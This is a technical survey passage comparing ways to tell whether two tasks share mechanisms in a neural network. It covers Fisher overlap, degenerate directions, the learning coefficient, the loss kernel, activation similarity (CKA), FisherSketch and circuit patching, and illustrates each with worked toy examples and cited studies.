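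A *degenerate direction* is a direction in weight space along which the weights can move with little or no change to the predictions on a task. A Fisher eigenvalue of zero guarantees this only for very small steps. For example, in the model f = u·v·x, with unit noise, x of mean square 1, and u = v = 0, the slope of the output is vx with respect to u and ux with respect to v. Both slopes are zero, so every entry of the Fisher matrix is zero. Moving either weight alone doesn't change the output, but raising both to 1 changes it from 0 to x, which is a KL divergence of 0.5.

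Deleting u or v from this model would have no effect, because both are already zero. Redundancy produces a case in which the network does depend on the weights. Suppose two parts of a network produce the numbers h₁ and h₂, and the output is

y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), with h₁ = h₂ = 1.

The sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so small changes to either part leave y at 1. The weights that produce h₁ and h₂ therefore have Fisher entries of zero. Removing one part also leaves y at 1, because the other is enough to reach the cap, but removing both lowers y to 0. Ablating one part at a time would miss this dependence, as the Fisher matrix does. Detecting it requires removing parts in combination, as in the test researchers added to parameter decomposition.

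Two tasks can share a redundant pair of parts, h₁ and h₂, even when their Fisher diagonals don't overlap. Let the output be a + min(1, h₁ + h₂) on task A and b + min(1, h₁ + h₂) on task B, where a and b are separate weights. Suppose the output of each part is set by its own weight, and list the Fisher diagonal entries for those two weights first, followed by a and b. The diagonals are then (0, 0, 1, 0) on task A and (0, 0, 0, 1) on task B. The Fréchet overlap and the Fisher alignment are both 0, although removing both parts would lower the output by 1 on each task.

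Fisher entries also shrink towards zero as the network learns the correct answer and becomes more confident in it. In the earlier two-class example, where p is the probability of the correct answer, the weight's entry of p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Suppose the weight supplies the whole difference between the logits, which is about 4.6 at p = 0.99. Deleting the weight returns p to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.64, but the formula ½dᵀFd gives 0.10. At p = 0.999, the KL divergence is 0.69 and the formula gives 0.02.

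Dividing by the trace corrects for this only if confidence shrinks every entry by the same factor, and confidence varies from one example to the next. Suppose a task has 95 examples at p = 0.99 and 5 at p = 0.5, all with equally sensitive logits. The 5 uncertain examples supply 57% of the Fisher total. An overlap score for this task would mainly reflect the weights that affect those 5 examples, which may not be the weights the network uses for the other 95.

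### A noise test on Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked for errors of this sort in trained networks because they suspected that a poor Fisher estimate was limiting elastic weight consolidation's performance on the Atari games. They trained an agent on one game, then measured its score over ten full games with random noise added to its weights and redrawn at every time step.

They compared three ways of distributing the noise. The first gave every weight the same amount. The second gave more noise to weights with smaller entries in the diagonal Fisher, which mimics the changes their penalty allows. The third confined the noise to the diagonal's *null space*, the weights estimated to have no effect on the output.

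Noise shaped by the inverse Fisher did less damage than uniform noise, whichever game the agent had learned, so the diagonal carries information about which weights matter. But noise in the null space, which should have done no damage, hurt play as much as the inverse-Fisher noise did. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the method is "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant", and that this is probably its chief limitation. They called estimating uncertainty from a single setting of the weights a significant weakness, and suggested that Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over weights, might improve on it.

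If the null-space entries were exactly zero, discarding the off-diagonal entries cannot explain the result. A diagonal entry is an average of squared slopes, so it is zero only if the slope is zero on every input. Every off-diagonal entry for that weight is then zero too, and the full matrix would have given the same result for that weight. The damage could have come from steps too large for the formula, as in the redundant network, or from the estimate, if noisy play led the agent into situations that the Fisher sample didn't cover. If the entries were tiny but not zero, many small effects could also have added up. The test doesn't separate these explanations, but under any of them a near-zero entry is weak evidence that a task can do without a weight.

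### Sensitivity that every task shares

Large entries cause the opposite error. Let s, a and b be three directions in weight space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and let

F_A = 100ssᵀ + aaᵀ and F_B = 100ssᵀ + bbᵀ.

Both tasks are very sensitive to s. Apart from that, task A depends only on a, and task B only on b. The Fisher alignment is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, and the Fréchet overlap is 100/101, or 0.99, both due entirely to the shared sensitivity to s.

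Alignment is especially prone to this because it squares the eigenvalues. Suppose each task has 1,000 directions of its own instead of one, each with an eigenvalue of 1. The shared direction now accounts for only 9% of each task's total sensitivity, and the Fréchet overlap falls to 0.09, but the alignment is still 0.91.

Theory gives reason to expect dominant directions in real networks. Karakida and colleagues showed that in wide networks with random weights, the average Fisher eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to the width while the largest grows in proportion to it. Making such a network ten times wider makes the largest eigenvalue a hundred times larger relative to the average. With plenty of data, the largest eigenvalue depends on how closely the gradients for different inputs align. In their model, gradients partly align with ReLU units even though the inputs are independent random noise.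 This alignment cannot come from a learned mechanism because the network is untrained.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, ran ten steps of noisy weight updates on an untrained model and recovered the label of every input by tracking which inputs' losses rose and fell together. They trace such correlations to the last layer, where changing one class's weights changes the loss on all inputs with that label. The same effect could account for some of the overlap near the output in the permuted-digit experiment.

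A high score therefore needs a baseline from unrelated tasks, measured on the same network. Shuffling one task's entries is not enough, because it shows how much overlap would arise if sensitivity fell on weights at random but breaks up any direction that all tasks share. For example, if s, a and b each correspond to a single weight in a network of 1,000 weights, shuffling gives an average alignment of about 0.001. A score of 0.9999 is far above that, but it is no evidence that A and B have anything special in common if a dozen unrelated tasks also score about 0.9999 with task A.

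The unrelated tasks should match the original pair in format, such as the number of classes and the length of the inputs, so that the baseline includes any sensitivity due to format alone. Choosing them takes some judgement because any two language tasks have something in common, if only that both require the network to read text.

Another option is to remove the common directions before comparing tasks. A researcher could average the Fisher matrices of many tasks and delete the average's top eigenvectors from each matrix. In the example, deleting s leaves aaᵀ for task A and bbᵀ for task B, and their alignment is 0. A pair of tasks that both depended on a would still have an alignment of 1. Before the deletion, the alignments of the two pairs differed by only 0.0001.

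Removing directions common to many tasks limits the comparison to what two tasks share that other tasks don't. This can discard a real shared mechanism, because some components serve almost every task. The result also depends on how many directions the researcher removes and on the coordinates, since rescaling the weights changes which directions are at right angles. What remains is small, so errors in estimating the Fisher matrices affect the score more.

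### What the weak directions contain

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) examined how removing a language model's less sensitive directions affects what it can do. They used K-FAC and about 20 million tokens of general text to estimate the Fisher for weight matrices in OLMo-2 7B. They then split each matrix into rank-one pieces and ordered them by Fisher eigenvalue, which they interpret as the curvature of the loss. In three late layers, they edited two MLP matrices per layer, keeping the highest-ranked pieces that made up 60% of the total curvature and deleting the rest.

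| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions answered from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The deleted pieces affected the models' output despite their low curvature. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on factual questions fell by as much as 78% for the rarest kinds of fact, such as who runs a company, but hardly changed for the most common kinds. Before a similar edit, an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels wrong repeated the wrong label on 81.6% of the mislabelled images and gave the correct label on 10.5%. After the edit, it repeated the wrong label on 3.5% and gave the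 correct label on 66.5%.

Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorized example curves sharply, which seems to contradict these results. Averaging over examples explains the difference. Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other example uses, and all of them have a curvature of 1 along one common direction. The average curvature is 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the common one, so the private directions end up at the bottom of the ranking even though each matters a great deal to one example.

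An overlap score that depends mainly on large eigenvalues therefore tends to compare the directions that many inputs use, and could miss the narrower directions used to recall particular facts. How much it misses depends on how broad the task is. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on general text, but a Fisher matrix computed only from arithmetic problems might well have large values for the pieces they deleted.

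The paper describes the high-curvature directions as implementing "shared mechanisms", which goes beyond what the experiment shows. The edit shows that many abilities survive when only those directions are kept, but two inputs can be sensitive to the same direction for different reasons. This happens in the one-neuron network, where both tasks are sensitive to the outgoing weight v. Merullo and colleagues are more cautious about the weak directions. They say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend on these directions, which could contain precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorized patterns.

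### Counting the directions that matter

*Singular learning theory*, developed by Sumio Watanabe, gives a way to count degenerate directions without relying only on the effects of small steps. Its central quantity for a trained network is the *local learning coefficient*, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For a single weight with loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½.

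*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) defines the *effective parameter count* as 2λ. Some two-weight examples show that this count can differ from the number of directions in which the loss curves at the minimum.

| Loss near the minimum | Directions with nonzero curvature | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 2 |
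| w₁² | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 1.5 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 1 |

The last row describes the model f = u·v·x, apart from a factor of ½. The loss stays at zero if only one of the weights moves away from zero, so the settings with zero loss form a cross. The effective parameter count is 1, even though the curvature at the centre suggests that both weights are completely free.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this freedom makes it harder to work out what a network computes, because much of what is in the weights doesn't affect the output. They propose rewriting the network so that only the parts that matter remain. To define which parts matter, they replace the training loss with a *behavioural loss*, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks. This loss is above zero whenever the two networks make different mistakes, even if their training losses are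 equal. Its matrix of second derivatives at the original weights is twice the Fisher matrix for squared error, so the learning coefficient extends the same measurement beyond second order.

The loss level ε is also kept above zero, because a trained network contains some noise that isn't worth explaining. The choice of ε can change the number of effective parameters. With the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. The weight counts as one effective parameter when ε is far below 0.0001, and as half of one when ε is far above it. How to choose ε is an open problem.

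Bushnaq and colleagues identify three structures that create degenerate directions: linearly dependent activations in a layer, linearly dependent gradients passed back to a layer, and ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. They also argue that networks made of separate modules should have more degeneracy, since freedom in one module doesn't interfere with freedom in another, and that training should therefore favour modular networks. This argument is heuristic and, as they acknowledge, leaves out the freedom to change the connections between modules.

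The learning coefficient counts effective parameters without identifying them, so two tasks can have equal coefficients and share no weights. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to identify what remains. Their method describes each layer's activations in new coordinates:

1. Find the principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which they vary most, and drop those with almost no variance.
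2. Working backwards from the output, measure how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer, and drop those with no effect.
3. Choose axes that should make each feature in one layer interact with as few features as possible in the next, and scale the axes by their importance.

They compared this *local interaction basis* with plain principal components. In small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the new basis needed fewer connections between layers to preserve accuracy, in every layer and for all five random seeds. In each layer, it also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. Correcting this direction whenever it was wrong raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network used it to distinguish the two.

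The results were less clear for small transformers trained on *modular addition*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. The new basis always needed fewer connections across the attention layer, but needed fewer across the MLP layer in only three of five seeds. In the language model GPT2-small, it gave slightly sparser connections in some layers, but its features were no easier to interpret than principal components and showed no sign of modules. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, it gave consistently sparser connections in the attention and MLP layers, but its features were again no easier to interpret.

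Bushnaq and colleagues' method assumes that a model has at most one feature per dimension of its activations. They suspect this assumption fails in language models, which may have many more features than dimensions. If they are right, discarding the directions that don't matter still leaves many computations mixed together in the rest. An overlap score would have the same problem even if it handled every degenerate direction perfectly.

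### The loss kernel

The method from *The Loss Kernel* compares inputs directly, by how their losses vary over a neighbourhood of weight settings. Adam and colleagues sample many settings around the trained weights θ\*, record the loss on every input at each one, and calculate the covariance for each pair of inputs z and z′:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; θ), ℓ(z′; θ)].

A setting θ has probability proportional to exp(−βL(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ\*‖²), where L is the training loss and θ\* is the trained weights. A larger β makes the sampling favour low loss more strongly, and a larger γ keeps it closer to the trained weights. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation.

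This measure improves on Fisher overlap by keeping the sign of the effect. In the earlier model f = wx, where raising w from 0 helps task A and hurts task B, the Fisher overlap is 1. But if w varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between the two losses is −0.99.

The kernel can also detect some dependence that the Fisher matrix misses. If two tasks both use f = u·v·x, with 0 as the correct answer, their losses vary together under any amount of noise, although both Fisher matrices are zero at u = v = 0. Dependence is harder to detect in the redundant network y = min(1, h₁ + h₂). If h₁ and h₂ vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has to fall by about seven standard deviations before the output changes, so in practice the samples would never reveal the dependence.

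Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. They gave each operation its own set of tokens to encourage the network to handle the two separately. They also proved that if each task's loss depends only on its own set of weights, the covariance between tasks is zero. In that case, L is a sum of two terms that share no weights, so the sampling probability is a product of two factors and the two sets of weights vary independently.

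The kernel, computed for 10,000 inputs, matched this prediction. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem were close to zero, while those within each operation were much larger. A map based on the correlations showed one cluster for each operation and a small third cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero.

The kernel clearly recovered the tasks, but it is less clear that it recovered mechanisms. Adam and colleagues say they don't understand the network well enough to know whether it uses separate weights for the two operations. Each task has its own tokens, and so its own embedding weights, which could explain much of the result. A useful control would be a network that learns addition twice, with different tokens each time. In the double-addition experiment by Csordás and colleagues, separate inputs and outputs were enough to produce two almost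 disjoint sets of weights for the same operation.

Even with separate weights, the two tasks could use similar algorithms. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so dividing two of them amounts to subtracting their exponents modulo 96. A network could in principle represent numbers differently for each task and then run much the same procedure on both.

The original objection, that shared sensitivity is not shared computation, applies to high correlations too. Suppose the one-neuron network y = v · relu(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂) gives the correct answer, 2, on both tasks. Adding small, equal noise to all three weights then produces a correlation of 0.64 between the losses, the same as the Fisher alignment, even though the neuron responds to f₁ on task A and to f₂ on task B.

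The correlation also depends on the sampling. It falls from 0.64 to 0.08 if β equals γ and both are large, and approaches zero as β grows relative to γ, even though both tasks still depend on v. A correlation near zero therefore does not prove that the tasks use separate weights. Adam and colleagues observed a similar dependence on γ in the image classifier Inception-v1. The inputs with the most strongly correlated losses tended to be images of similar colour when γ was low and related kinds of object when it was high.

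The objection holds for any choice of β and γ. The losses are the same at every setting of the weights whether f₁ and f₂ mark the same word in two languages or two unrelated things, so the kernel is the same too. Adam and colleagues describe the kernel as a measure of "functional correlation, not causation", useful for finding pairs of inputs on which to examine the network's internal computation more closely.

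## Fisher overlap compared with similarity of activations

The Fisher matrix and the loss kernel both describe what happens when the weights change. Researchers can also compare a network's activations on two tasks without changing the weights. If both kinds of comparison suggest that the tasks are similar, they are not two separate pieces of evidence for a shared mechanism, because every gradient is computed using the activations.

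### What goes into a gradient

Consider a layer that multiplies its input activations a by a matrix of weights, and let e be the layer's *error*, the slope of the loss with respect to each of its outputs. In the last layer of a classifier, e is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the labelled answer. As in K-FAC, the slope for the weight from input j to output i is eᵢaⱼ, so the dot product between the gradients of two examples is

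Σ eᵢaⱼe′ᵢa′ⱼ = (a·a′)(e·e′).

For this layer, the numerator of Fisher alignment, which averages the square of this dot product, is therefore

E[(a·a′)²(e·e′)²].

Suppose a = (1, 2), a′ = (2, 1), e = (0.5, −0.5) and e′ = (−0.5, 0.5). Then a·a′ = 4 and e·e′ = −0.5, and the pair contributes (−2)² = 4. It would contribute the same amount if the errors pointed in the same direction, and nothing if either dot product were zero. Overlap is therefore high when both the activations and the errors of the two tasks tend to lie along the same line, in either direction. (In layers that process several tokens, each gradient is a sum over tokens, and the two factors don't separate so neatly.)

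Neither factor identifies a computation. The activations show what reached the layer, but not how earlier layers produced it. The errors show how the loss would respond to a change in the layer's outputs, but not what later layers do with those outputs. In the output layer of the one-neuron network, both factors match perfectly even though the neuron detects a different feature on each task.

Sweeney splits the alignment of an output layer into three factors: the cosine between the two tasks' activation matrices, E[aaᵀ], the cosine between their error matrices, E[eeᵀ], and a correction for how activations and errors pair up within each task.

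The correction can be large. Suppose a and e are both (1, 0) on half of task A's examples and both (0, 1) on the other half. Task B has the same activations and errors but pairs a = (1, 0) with e = (0, 1) and a = (0, 1) with e = (1, 0). Both cosines are 1, but every gradient from A is orthogonal to every gradient from B, so the alignment is 0. A method that treats activations and errors as independent, as K-FAC does, would give an alignment of 1.

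This explains why the independent version ranked pairs of vision transformers badly. The correction ranged from 0.35 to 1.11 and tended to be smallest when the product of the two cosines was largest. In ResNet-50, where the independent version worked well, the correction tended to rise with that product.

### Identical activations, zero overlap

The most common score for comparing activations is *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. It takes two sets of activations for the same inputs. For each set, it subtracts the mean and tabulates the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is high when the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both sets. Researchers mostly use it to compare two networks, because it needs matching inputs and a network compared with itself on the same inputs always scores 1. For two tasks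 with different inputs in one network, Sweeney uses the cosine between the activation matrices.

Sweeney proves that no score based only on activations can determine the alignment of the output layer. Suppose a network labels the same photographs in two ways, by breed of dog and by colour of collar. Its output layer has one row of weights for each breed and each colour, and on each task it assigns probability only to that task's labels. Each task's errors are then zero on the other task's labels, so e·e′ is zero for every pair of examples with one from each task, and the alignment is 0. But the activations entering the output layer are identical for the two tasks, so any score based only on them gives the same value as for a task compared with itself, where the alignment is 1.

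The proof applies only to the last layer, and it depends on restricting the probabilities to each task's labels, since otherwise the errors would overlap. Everything before the output layer runs identically on both tasks, so zero Fisher overlap here does not mean that the tasks use separate mechanisms.

A test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, illustrates this. Sweeney trained a network on 50 classes, froze everything except the output layer, and retrained that layer on the other 50. The error cosine between the two sets of classes was 0, so the output-layer alignment was also 0. The retrained network still reached 49.5% accuracy, compared with 60.8% when the classes were the same and 2% for guessing. Features learned for one set of classes were evidently useful for the other.

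In trained vision transformers, CKA correlated only loosely with the exact output-layer alignment, at 0.43 across 40 pairs. The error cosine alone correlated more strongly, at 0.78. Each pair consisted of two copies of a network fine-tuned on the same dataset with different random seeds. Sweeney excluded pairs trained on different datasets because they had no labels in common, which made their alignment zero by construction. The 0.43 correlation is therefore evidence that the two scores can diverge, but it doesn't measure how well they agree across different tasks. They agreed better in small feedforward networks, where CKA correlated at 0.77 with output-layer alignment and at 0.90 with alignment over all the weights.

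### Choosing what to train on

Sweeney's main tests compare how well the two scores predict what a language model should train on to improve at a given task. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so storing one task's error matrix would take about 61 GiB.

FisherSketch avoids this with random signs. Let r and s be random lists of +1s and −1s, with r as long as a and s as long as e. Averaged over many random draws, (r·a)(r·a′) equals a·a′. FisherSketch computes (r·a)(s·e) for two independent draws of r and s and multiplies the results, which gives one number per example. The product of two examples' numbers averages to (a·a′)²(e·e′)², the quantity in the identity. Averaging over a task's examples and repeating with 4,096 sets of draws gives a 16 KB summary of the task, and the cosine between two tasks' summaries estimates the tasks' alignment.

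In the first test, the tasks differed only in the words for the answer. The model read a yes-or-no question followed by "The answer is", and had to continue with a word from one of six pairs, such as Yes/No, True/False or Correct/Wrong, with a different pair for each task. Its activations at that point can't depend on a word that comes later, so they were the same for all six tasks. In the second test, the tasks were 100 collections of text, with 12 or 13 drawn from each of eight datasets, including news articles, film reviews and Wikipedia. For each target task, Sweeney fine-tuned the model on other tasks and recorded which one reduced the loss on the target most. The table shows how often each method picked that task.

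| Method | Answer words only | 100 text collections |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 4.2% |
| Activation cosine | 20% | 46.3% |
| Error cosine | 72.2% | 41.3% |
| FisherSketch | 66.7% | 45.7% |

When only the answer words changed, activation similarity did no better than chance. On the text collections, it did about as well as FisherSketch. The 0.6-point difference is well within the variation between random seeds, and both methods' choices achieved about 98.4% of the best possible gain. Many of their wrong choices must therefore have been almost as good as the best one, which is unsurprising when a dozen collections come from the same dataset.

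FisherSketch's advantage in the first test also depends on its use of the empirical Fisher. The true Fisher depends only on the model's own predictions, which are identical for all six tasks because the prompts and weights are the same. Every pair of tasks would therefore have an alignment of 1, and the true Fisher would do no better than activation similarity.

More importantly, both tests measure transfer, and good transfer doesn't require a shared mechanism. One of the six word pairs was Yes/No with the meanings swapped, so the model had to answer "No" when the answer was yes. The error cosine between the ordinary and swapped versions was 0.91, and training on the swapped version reduced the loss on the ordinary one. For questions whose answer was yes, the probability of "Yes" rose from about 5% to 30%. But the probability of "No", the wrong answer, was about 60%, twice as high. Sweeney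 explains that the model had mainly learned to answer with one of those two words.

A rough calculation shows why the error cosine is so high. If the model initially gives little probability to either word, each error is close to −1 for the labelled word and 0 elsewhere, so the error matrix mostly reflects how often each word is the label. If 60% of the answers are yes, the diagonal entries for "Yes" and "No" are about (0.6, 0.4) in the ordinary version and (0.4, 0.6) in the swapped one, which gives a cosine of 0.92. By the same reasoning, questions about grammar and geography would have an error cosine near 1 if both took yes-or-no answers in similar proportions.

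CKA sometimes predicted transfer better than gradients did. Sweeney also compared image tasks with different sets of labels, where comparing output layers makes little sense. On these tasks, CKA had a rank correlation of about 0.67 with transfer, while the scores based on gradients inside the network reached at most 0.32.

### Whether the tasks must share inputs

*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, ICLR 2026) argues that these comparisons need a stricter design. It claims that gradient alignment "reflects shared mechanistic structure" when two tasks use the same inputs, but reveals nothing about how the tasks are related when the inputs are different.

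Their tasks are to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. One network processes the molecules for every task and has a separate output layer for each. They average each task's gradients over its molecules and take the cosine between the averages, which, unlike Fisher alignment, keeps the sign. They then compare these cosines with the correlations between the measured properties. For 27 kinds of drug side effect, all recorded for the same 1,427 compounds, the correlation between the two sets of values was 0.94. When they reduced the proportion of shared compounds, it stayed above 0.65 down to about 40% overlap and fell below 0.25 when the overlap was under 30%.

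The main problem is that Zhang and Cheng treat correlations between the tasks' labels as the right answer. Two properties can be correlated because of one biological process or several, and a network can predict correlated properties in different ways. On a shared input, the activations entering the shared part of the network are the same for both tasks, so the sign of the gradients' dot product in a layer depends on the errors, which depend on the labels. We should therefore expect the gradients to roughly match the labels' correlations whatever the network computes. To address the risk of circularity, Zhang and Cheng also used synthetic tasks whose relationships they designed, and the correlation there was 0.63. They also grouped tasks by gradient and compared the groups with known biological pathways. The match was good for fine groupings, such as tests of one receptor and of its binding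 site, but poor for broad ones.

The threshold is also less firm than it looks. Zhang and Cheng's own analysis showed that half of the decline came from the label correlations, which became unreliable as fewer compounds were left to compute them from. In a set of 21 tasks on kinases, a family of enzymes, the average overlap was only about 20%, yet the correlation was 0.67. Zhang and Cheng attribute this to pairs with much higher overlap than average. That is plausible, but it means a dataset's average overlap is a poor guide to whether its gradients are informative.

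Their theoretical claim, that gradients from separate inputs carry no information about how tasks are related, is false as stated. A counterexample is the model f = wx with w = 0 and squared-error loss, where the correct answer is x on task A and −x on task B. The slope of the loss is −x² for any example from A and x² for any example from B, so the gradients always point in opposite directions, even if the tasks share no inputs. If the correct answer were x on both tasks, the gradients would always point in the same direction.

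The decline in their experiment may have a simpler cause, which is that they measured gradients over the last 20% of training, when each task's average gradient is close to zero. The remaining gradient depends largely on which molecules are in the sample, so it can match between tasks only if the molecules match. Fisher matrices don't have this problem, because squared gradients don't cancel. For example, FisherSketch chose the best source about eleven times as often as chance on Sweeney's text collections, even though each collection had separate texts.

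When two tasks use different inputs, their gradients can align because the inputs are similar. Gradient overlap includes the factor (a·a′)², the squared dot product of the activations. Some of FisherSketch's success probably came from recognizing text from the same dataset. Using the same inputs for both tasks removes this confounder and leaves a comparison of backpropagated errors. Even then, not every Fisher score is informative. Zhang and Cheng report that on molecular tasks, Task2Vec had a correlation of about zero with the label correlations, compared with 0.65 for gradient cosines. This may be partly because Task2Vec ignores the signs of gradients.

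### What activation similarity leaves open

Activation similarity is also imperfect evidence of shared mechanisms, partly because it has several causes. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models, and varied how much training data and how many tasks each pair shared. CKA rose with both kinds of overlap in nearly all their experiments, and combining them had the strongest effect. To separate the effects of data and task, they also built a set of images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit, so that two networks could train on identical images but learn different labels. A high CKA between two networks may therefore reflect shared training data more than any shared mechanism.

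CKA, like Fisher overlap, depends on coordinates. Suppose two networks have the same two activations, which vary independently with variance 1. Multiplying the second activation by 10 in one network, and dividing the weights applied to it by 10, leaves the outputs unchanged but lowers CKA from 1 to 0.71. Rotations have no effect on CKA, but most other invertible changes do.

A large activation can dominate CKA even if the network never uses it. Suppose two networks each have two activations. The first has variance 1, is unrelated between the networks, and alone determines each network's output. The second has variance 100 and is identical in both networks. Their CKA is 0.9999. Fisher alignment doesn't fully solve this problem, because a weight of zero attached to the large activation can still have a large Fisher entry.

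*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compares models by their outputs, which avoids the choice of coordinates. For each model, Picozzi measures the Fisher–Rao distance between its next-token probabilities for every pair of texts in a fixed set, then checks whether two models rank the pairs in the same order. This distance comes from Fisher information about the output probabilities, not about the weights. Across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for outputs, compared with 0.62 for activations in the middle layers and 0.61 for activations in the last layer.

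Neither the lower figures for activations nor the higher figure shows whether the models work in the same way inside. Activation distances can change while behaviour stays the same, and the ten models included both transformers and recurrent networks, which carry a summary forward from one token to the next instead of using attention. Picozzi also trained three architectures on artificial languages. The language accounted for nearly all the differences in output geometry, and changing the architecture made almost no difference. Output geometry is therefore a good description of what a model has learned to predict, but networks with very different internal mechanisms can share it.

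Picozzi's method can also weight activations by their effect on predictions. A small change d to the activations produces a KL divergence of about ½dᵀGd between the original and changed predictions, where G is the equivalent for activations of the Fisher matrix for weights. In 99 measurements across 11 models, the actual divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one. Weighting a comparison by G would discount the large unused activation in the earlier example, but it would not show what produced the activations that affect the predictions. This is one reason researchers swap activations between inputs.

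### Reading the two scores together

High similarity on both scores is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both scores depend on a·a′. It shows that a layer receives similar activations on the two tasks and that both losses are sensitive to similar changes in its outputs. That is a good reason to look for a shared component there, but it doesn't establish a shared role, since both scores are also at their maximum in the output layer of the one-neuron network.

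Low scores on both measures don't rule out a shared algorithm either. Both scores are zero in the network that doubles each feature with a separate neuron, even though the operation is the same for each feature. A researcher can conclude only that the tasks depend on different parts of that layer.

Task pairs with similar activations but low Fisher alignment are fairly common. Among 700 language tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, Sweeney found 121 with a close neighbour in activations but not in alignment. For one pair, the activation similarity was 0.90 and the alignment 0.09. The output layer receives similar information on such tasks but would need to change differently to improve at each. We can reasonably expect less transfer between them through that layer, but the dog and collar tasks show that we can't infer that earlier layers compute different things.

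Only 11 of the 700 tasks showed the reverse pattern, partly for an arithmetical reason. In the output layer, the alignment is the product of the activation cosine, the error cosine and the pairing correction. The error cosine can't exceed 1, so the alignment can be higher than the activation cosine only if the pairing correction is greater than 1. Across a whole network, the pattern can also arise when the alignment comes mostly from one layer and the activations from another. Researchers should therefore compute both scores for the same layer before interpreting a disagreement.

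## Fisher overlap compared with circuits and ablations

Circuit researchers remove parts of the network, whereas Fisher overlap and activation similarity are measured with the network intact. Removing parts gives stronger evidence that two tasks need the same ones, but counting the parts they share is open to the same objection as Fisher overlap.

### How researchers find a circuit

The usual starting point is a *clean* input and a *corrupted* input with the same form but a different correct answer. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), a clean input might be "Alice and Ben went out. Ben gave a ring to", where the correct next word is "Alice". Changing the second "Ben" to "Alice" gives a corrupted input, for which the correct next word is "Ben".

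In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on the clean input but replace one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the network's preference for "Alice" over "Ben" drops sharply, the component carried information that distinguishes the two inputs. *Path patching* changes only what one component sends to another, so researchers can work backwards from the answer to find which components affect which others.

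Every patch needs its own run, which is slow in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Attribution patching* instead estimates the effect of each patch as

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a,

where a and a′ are the clean and corrupted activations and m is a measure of performance, such as the difference between two logits. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the network this way.

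The slope in this formula causes the same problem as in the Fisher matrix. Suppose the output is min(1, h), where h is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching h lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at h = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A refinement called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. With h at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the average slope is 0.6 and the estimate is −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

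EAP-IG can detect redundancy that patching one part at a time misses. In the earlier network y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), suppose both parts are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. EAP-IG gives each part a score of −0.6 because it averages the slopes while moving both parts together.

A circuit consists of the highest-scoring components or connections. To test it, researchers corrupt everything outside it and compute its *faithfulness*,

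(m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the full network's performance, m_∅ its performance on the corrupted input, and m_C its performance when only the circuit keeps its clean activations. A value of 1 means that the circuit recovers the full network's performance.

A patching score measures the effect of changing a component's activation from its clean value to its corrupted one. A component that behaves identically on both inputs therefore scores zero, even if its weights have large Fisher entries. This is an advantage when the corrupted input is well chosen, because it removes some of the sensitivity that comes from the format alone. But a different corrupted input can give a different circuit.

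### Sensitivity and ablation in the same model

No study appears to have measured both Fisher overlap and circuit overlap for the same pairs of tasks in the same model, so any comparison between the two is indirect. The closest evidence comes from a single task, predicting closing brackets in nested strings such as ( [ ] ). *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compared sensitivity with ablation on this task for the 144 attention heads and MLP blocks of the language model Pythia-1B.

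Changing a component's weights changes its output, and patching that changed output into the original network gives exactly the same predictions. Every weight change inside a component is therefore equivalent to an activation patch. The Fisher matrix describes very small patches of this kind, while an ablation is one large patch.

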